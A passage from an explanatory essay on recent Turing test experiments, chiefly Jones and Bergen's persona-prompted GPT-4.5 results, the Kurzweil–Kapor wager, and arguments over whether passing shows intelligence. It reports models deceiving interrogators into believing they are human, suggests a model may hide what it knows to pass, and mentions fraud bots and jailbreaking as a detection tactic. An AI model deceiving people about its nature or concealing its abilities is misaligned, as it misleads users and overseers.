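| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, formal student | None | 37 | 3% |
| Restrepo Echavarría | ChatGPT-4 | 7 minutes | 10 | 10% |
| Rahimov and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, no human-like prompt | 5 minutes | 29 | 7% |
| Rahimov and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, human-like prompt | 5 minutes | 31 | 29% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4o, no persona | 5 minutes | 125 | 21% |
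| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5, persona | 5 minutes | 254 | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5, persona | 15 minutes | 150 | 59% |

### Design, model or prompt?

None of the failures directly contradicts the GPT-4.5 result, because none of these groups tested GPT-4.5 or used the persona prompt. A model that fails with one prompt might pass with another, and passing with one is enough to show that it can pass.

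Comparisons within a single design suggest that the model and the prompt strongly affect the results. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. In the enhanced test, the human-like prompt raised Llama 3.2 1B from 7% to 29%, though with only about thirty games in each condition. Zhang and colleagues' judges had perfect accuracy at first but made errors when the model and its safeguards changed.

There is less evidence on how the test's design affects results when the model stays the same. When Jones and Bergen tripled the time limit on Prolific, LLaMa's win rate with the persona fell by nine percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. Rahimov and colleagues found a much bigger effect, but partly because they compared two different kinds of rate. Temtsin and colleagues' interrogators, who had no time limit and a proper rehearsal, might have caught GPT-4.5 too. The obvious next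 experiment is to test a strong model with the persona prompt in their set-up. GPT-4.5 is no longer available, but LLaMa-3.1-405B is free to download and has already passed two versions of Jones and Bergen's test.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

A much stricter test has been pending since 2002, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor publicly bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). Kapor bet that none would. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

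Under the rules in Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test*, a committee that includes Kurzweil and Kapor, or their representatives, chooses three judges and three people to compete with one computer. According to the terms quoted in Mantic's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, the judges must not know the human competitors, even by reputation. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text message for two hours, for a total of 24 hours.

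Jones and Bergen's interrogators had about two and a half minutes with each witness in a five-minute game, while a judge in the wager has nearly fifty times as long. The committee could also choose judges who know how language models behave. But a single trial is weak statistical evidence because only three people judge the computer, and three judges tossing coins would all call it a machine one time in eight.

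Jones and Bergen's results don't settle Kurzweil's bet, since their longest games lasted 15 minutes. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expect him to win. In answer to Barnett's question (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, they put the chance of a computer passing under the bet's rules at 85%.

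## Whether passing shows intelligence

Turing proposed the imitation game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", so he must have thought that passing had some bearing on the answer. As Jones and Bergen read him, people who can't distinguish a machine from a person have no grounds for saying that the person is intelligent and the machine isn't. Applied to their results, the argument runs:

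1. If people can't tell a machine from a person in open conversation, they have no ground for calling only the person intelligent.
2. People couldn't tell GPT-4.5, GPT-5 or LLaMa-3.1-405B from a person when the model had the persona prompt.
3. So people who call each other intelligent have no ground for denying that these models are.

Nobody can observe another person's thoughts, so people judge each other's minds by what they say and do. The argument for taking a pass as a sign of intelligence is that it seems unfair to hold a machine to a different standard.

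But people usually have more evidence than one conversation. An interrogator may know nothing else about the two witnesses, but everyone else knows that most adults have been to school and held jobs, and that researchers have tested language models in thousands of other ways. The first premise is plausible only if it means that the conversation itself gives no reason to treat the two differently. Other evidence could still count for or against the machine.

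### What the interrogators tried to find out

Turing wanted questions about "almost any one of the fields of human endeavor". In one of his examples, an interrogator asks a witness why their sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day, and the witness answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. Turing likened this to an oral examination, which can show whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it parrot fashion.

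Jones and Bergen's interrogators were free to test knowledge or reasoning, but they did so in only 12% of games. If an interrogator can't tell two witnesses apart, that is evidence that they are equally able only in areas where the questions would have revealed a difference. Two people may seem alike in a chat about their weekends, for example, but differ enormously at algebra.

Jones and Bergen suggest that people no longer consider reasoning a good way to recognise a human, because computers have become so good at it. That would make small talk a sensible way to question a witness. A hard maths question might still expose a modern model, but probably because it answered too well. Bergen said in UC San Diego's announcement that the models won by making mistakes as a human would. AI systems now solve research-level problems in mathematics, so we no longer depend on this test for evidence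 about their intelligence. A model may even have to hide much of what it knows to pass.

The persona results also suggest that the test measures something other than intelligence. The persona prompt, which included instructions to use slang, doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, presumably without a comparable increase in the model's intelligence.

### Are people too easily fooled?

Jones and Bergen trace the worry that people are poor judges of intelligence to the philosopher Keith Gunderson in 1964 and to Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, who argued in 1995 that passing the test was not a sensible goal for AI. Marcus agrees with Hayes and Ford and calls the Turing test a test of human gullibility.

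The critics' main evidence is the ELIZA effect. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) relates it to a 1944 film whose viewers can hardly help seeing moving triangles and circles as characters with motives. Rapaport also describes a conversation in which someone pretended to be Hamlet while talking to ELIZA. The program repeated an earlier remark at a point where it happened to fit, and the user replied, "How interesting! I never thought of that!", although the new idea about the play was the user's own. The Oxford philosopher Peter Millican, quoted in Communications of the ACM, said that deceiving people had turned out to be much easier than anyone expected, which somewhat undermines the test.

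ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o without a persona in the three-party tests. Marcus says that ChatGPT without the persona "gets beaten by ELIZA". This overstates the result for GPT-4o, since the difference could easily be due to chance, and it is wrong for GPT-4.5, which had a higher win rate than ELIZA even without the persona.

Gullibility matters less in a three-party test than Marcus suggests. An interrogator who thinks any fluent text comes from a mind still has to choose between two witnesses, so gullibility could help a machine reach 50%, but not the 73% that GPT-4.5 reached.

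Jones and Bergen found that in the games ELIZA won, many interrogators had picked it as the human because it didn't behave like an AI. One noted that "they were sarcastic", and another wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". These interrogators expected a modern chatbot to be polite, and ELIZA wasn't. This makes it harder to infer intelligence from a pass, because an interrogator may choose a witness for its rudeness rather than its intelligence.

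### Can a model win by tricks alone?

Marcus compares GPT-4.5 with Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that posed as a Ukrainian boy. When Goostman could not answer, it changed the subject, asked a question or made a joke. Marcus thinks GPT-4.5's success is likewise "in no small part about the tricks", because it needed instructions to play a young introvert who used slang.

Jones and Bergen accept that this is partly right, since interrogators often gave linguistic style as their reason. But they argue that a model can't pass by superficial tricks alone, even if it might fail for superficial reasons, because in a three-party test it has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with.

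This doesn't follow if interrogators judge by style. Suppose both witnesses can manage small talk, and the interrogator picks whichever writes more casually. A model that uses slang well would then beat most people who write in full sentences. Competing against a real person makes the test harder, but only in the respects the interrogator compares.

A weaker version of their reply does hold. Style can decide a game only if the machine hasn't already been identified, so the model must also follow the conversation, stay consistent and respond sensibly to odd questions. The results fit this, because the instructions were not enough by themselves. LLaMa did worse than GPT-4.5 with the same persona prompt, and the tiny Llama model that Rahimov and colleagues tested usually lost even when told to behave like a person. However, GPT-4.5 may just have been better at the slang.

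An experimenter could separate style from content by having software rewrite every message, human or machine, in the same plain English before the interrogator reads it. If GPT-4.5 then won about half its games, its lead over people would seem to come from style. If it won far fewer, it would seem to have needed style even to pass.

Playing a convincing teenager might itself take social intelligence. Jones told Communications of the ACM for an article about the earlier tests that the Turing test could demonstrate a flexible social intelligence, but was unsure whether it could identify a more general intelligence. In the three-party tests, though, the experimenters supplied some of the social understanding by choosing the character.

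### How a machine can seem more human than people

Interrogators can judge a machine to be human more often than they judge actual humans to be, which sounds paradoxical. Jones and Bergen argue that this happens because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and AI behave. A person who writes carefully and helpfully may match their idea of a chatbot better than a curt, ignorant chatbot does.

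A simple model shows how this can happen even when interrogators know what the average person is like. Suppose they judge by a single trait, such as how casually a witness writes, and pick the witness closer to the human average. Suppose also that people's scores on this trait follow a bell curve around that average. A machine 0.35 standard deviations from the average will beat everyone further from it, about 73% of people. A machine exactly at the average would win every game. Most individuals are unusual in some way, so a machine can be more typical than they are.

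Interrogators' expectations may be quite inaccurate, and they can change. If people come to expect chatbots to use slang and make typing errors, the persona that worked in 2025 might start to help interrogators identify the machine. Jones and Bergen accept that the test's results could change quickly for this reason.

In a strict sense, GPT-4.5's 73% win rate is a failure to be indistinguishable from a human. An interrogator who always picked the witness that seemed less human would have been right 73% of the time against GPT-4.5, so the conversations contained information that separated the machine from the people. By this standard, LLaMa, at 56%, did better than GPT-4.5.

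Jones and Bergen answer that some people would regularly beat other people too, and nobody would conclude that the winner was a machine. They think a successful machine need only seem more humanlike than most people, just as it might write better poetry than most people. But their answer shows only that some people might be distinguishable from others in the same way, not that GPT-4.5 was indistinguishable from the people it played against.

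This makes little difference to the argument about intelligence. An interrogator who finds the machine more human than the person has even less reason, from the conversation alone, to call only the person intelligent.

### Stored replies and the Chinese room

Better interrogators might remove many of these problems, but the philosophers Ned Block and John Searle argued that even a perfect performance would not be enough to show intelligence.

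In 1981 Block imagined a machine, often called Blockhead, that works from a gigantic table. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* describes the table as storing the first few minutes of every likely conversation. The machine finds the conversation so far and prints the reply stored there. It could talk as sensibly as the people who filled in the table, but any intelligence in its answers would be theirs. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how something produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

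No one could build such a table for a conversation of more than a few messages. Suppose, conservatively, that the interrogator has only a thousand sensible things to type at each turn. A conversation with four messages from the interrogator, the typical number in the five-minute games, would need about a trillion (1,000⁴) stored replies. One with eleven, as in the 15-minute games, would need about 10³³, far more than all the world's computers could hold. LLaMa has 405 billion parameters, so it can't be storing a separate reply for every conversation and must produce its replies in some other way. LLaMa therefore isn't Block's machine, but this argument relies on knowing something about LLaMa's insides, which rather supports Block's point.

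Searle published the Chinese room thought experiment in 1980. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's. The person still doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle argued that a computer running a program doesn't either. A common reply is that the whole system of person, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and would still not understand Chinese.

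If Searle is right, no computer program understands anything merely by running. His argument would apply equally to a program that proved new theorems, so it isn't a problem specific to the Turing test. The argument is also about understanding, so someone who uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve problems could accept Searle's conclusion and still call a program intelligent.

Rapaport thinks a machine's inner workings are irrelevant to the judge. People don't check how someone's neurons fire before deciding they are intelligent. A language model may only predict the next word, but Rapaport compares that description to answering "What are you doing?" with "firing neurons". Millière, by contrast, argues in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken* that behaviour can reveal only so much about intelligence, and wants researchers to uncover the mechanisms that produce it.

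Rapaport is right about how people judge each other, but people have a good reason to skip the inspection in that case. They know that other people have brains like their own, so similar talk probably has similar causes. A language model learned to talk from human writing, so it would produce humanlike talk about feelings whether or not anything humanlike lay behind it. The same conversation is therefore weaker evidence about a model's mind than about a person's, and the first premise does not account for this difference.

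### Credulous and incredulous judges

Some disagreement about whether machines have passed comes from different ideas of who should judge. Rapaport distinguishes credulous judges, who have an ordinary conversation and take the machine to be intelligent because nothing seems wrong, from incredulous judges, who are experts probing for the abilities that intelligence requires. Rapaport thinks language models have passed with the credulous public but not with incredulous experts.

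Jones and Bergen's interrogators don't fit neatly into either group. They knew one witness was a machine and were trying to identify it, so they were more suspicious than someone using a chatbot at home, but few questioned the witnesses as an expert would.

Rapaport lists 18 things that an incredulous judge might look for, including a model of the world, concern for truth, and the ability to make plans and carry them out. Rapaport warns that models may already have some of these, and the claim that they can't plan is out of date now that they work as agents on long software tasks. Even so, the list is a better guide to what an intelligence test should cover than five minutes of conversation about someone's day.

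Rapaport mainly concludes that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a machine to be intelligent, because people will trust and rely on the machine either way. Rapaport compares the test to a televised cooking competition, in which the winner depends on the judges' tastes. People's trust and reliance are a sound reason to study how they react to chatbots, but Rapaport's conclusion replaces the question of whether passing shows intelligence without answering it. Rapaport also partly departs from this conclusion by saying that current language models lack many features that intelligence requires, which only makes sense if there is more to intelligence than the judge's reaction.

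### Who counts passing as evidence

An article in The Conversation argues that passing is good evidence of intelligence, although failing is not good evidence against it. The claim about failing is clearly right, since an intelligent machine might fail by knowing too much or refusing to pretend. The harder it is for an unintelligent machine to pass, the better evidence passing is. ELIZA's failure shows that not every chatbot can pass, but the importance of the persona suggests that passing takes more than intelligence.

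Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, answer yes to the question in their title. (One of them, Leon Bergen, is a linguist and computer scientist at UC San Diego and should not be confused with Benjamin Bergen.) They don't rest their case on the Turing test. According to Johnson, who described the comment for the university, they consider three levels of evidence:

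| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation |
| Expert | Gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs |

They think that leading models meet the first two levels, and that the third is too much to ask because few humans meet it. Their conclusion depends mostly on the expert level. Good conversation alone would be weak support for that conclusion, and the Turing test adds little once a model meets the expert level.

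Rapaport also counts the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who published a defence of AI cognition in 2025, among those who infer from a pass that language models show signs of thinking. They recommend studying models as psychologists study people, through what they say and do. Rapaport quotes their caution, which bears on Turing's sonnet example, that a model may give a sensible justification for an answer even though it played no part in producing the answer. Rapaport points out that the same may be true of people.

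Others think the test is a poor way to assess intelligence. Tim Bayne and Iwan Williams titled their 2023 comment "The Turing test is not a good benchmark for thought in LLMs". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who wrote about the test and shifting conceptions of intelligence in *Science* in 2024, told Communications of the ACM that people have taken the idea "too literally". Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, proposes letting communities decide what counts as intelligent instead of using a test that rewards deceiving people.

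### Humanlikeness and counterfeit people

Jones and Bergen suggest that the Turing test measures humanlikeness, and they don't claim to have shown that GPT-4.5 is intelligent. In 1950, they suggest, a lack of intelligence looked like the main thing that would stop a machine from seeming human. To the extent that the test does measure intelligence, they want it considered alongside other evidence. Its advantage over most AI benchmarks is that an interrogator can follow up on any answer that seems weak, while most benchmarks use fixed questions that may have been in a model's training data.

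Jones and Bergen are more confident that the test measures the ability to deceive and substitutability, meaning whether a machine can take a person's place without anyone noticing, than that it measures intelligence. Jones called the test "a game about lying for the models". Their results support this reading much more directly, because the models' task was to make people believe something false, and they succeeded.

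In 2023, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called machines that pass as human "counterfeit people". Jones and Bergen worry that such machines could displace real friendships, and that the companies controlling them could influence what their users think and do. They also borrow Dennett's comparison with counterfeit money, suggesting that people may come to value real conversation less if nobody can tell it from fake. These are predictions about society, and a game between strangers that lasts at most 15 minutes can't test them.

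The risk of fraud is closer to what Jones and Bergen measured. Bergen mentions bots that persuade people to hand over their social security numbers, vote for a party or buy a product. Passing as human may be easier for such bots than it was in the experiment, because the interrogators were told to expect a machine and a fraudster's target gets no warning. But a fraudster also has to persuade someone to part with money or information, which the models never had to do. Jones and Bergen suggest trying to teach people the tactics that seemed to work best for spotting a machine, such as trying to jailbreak it.
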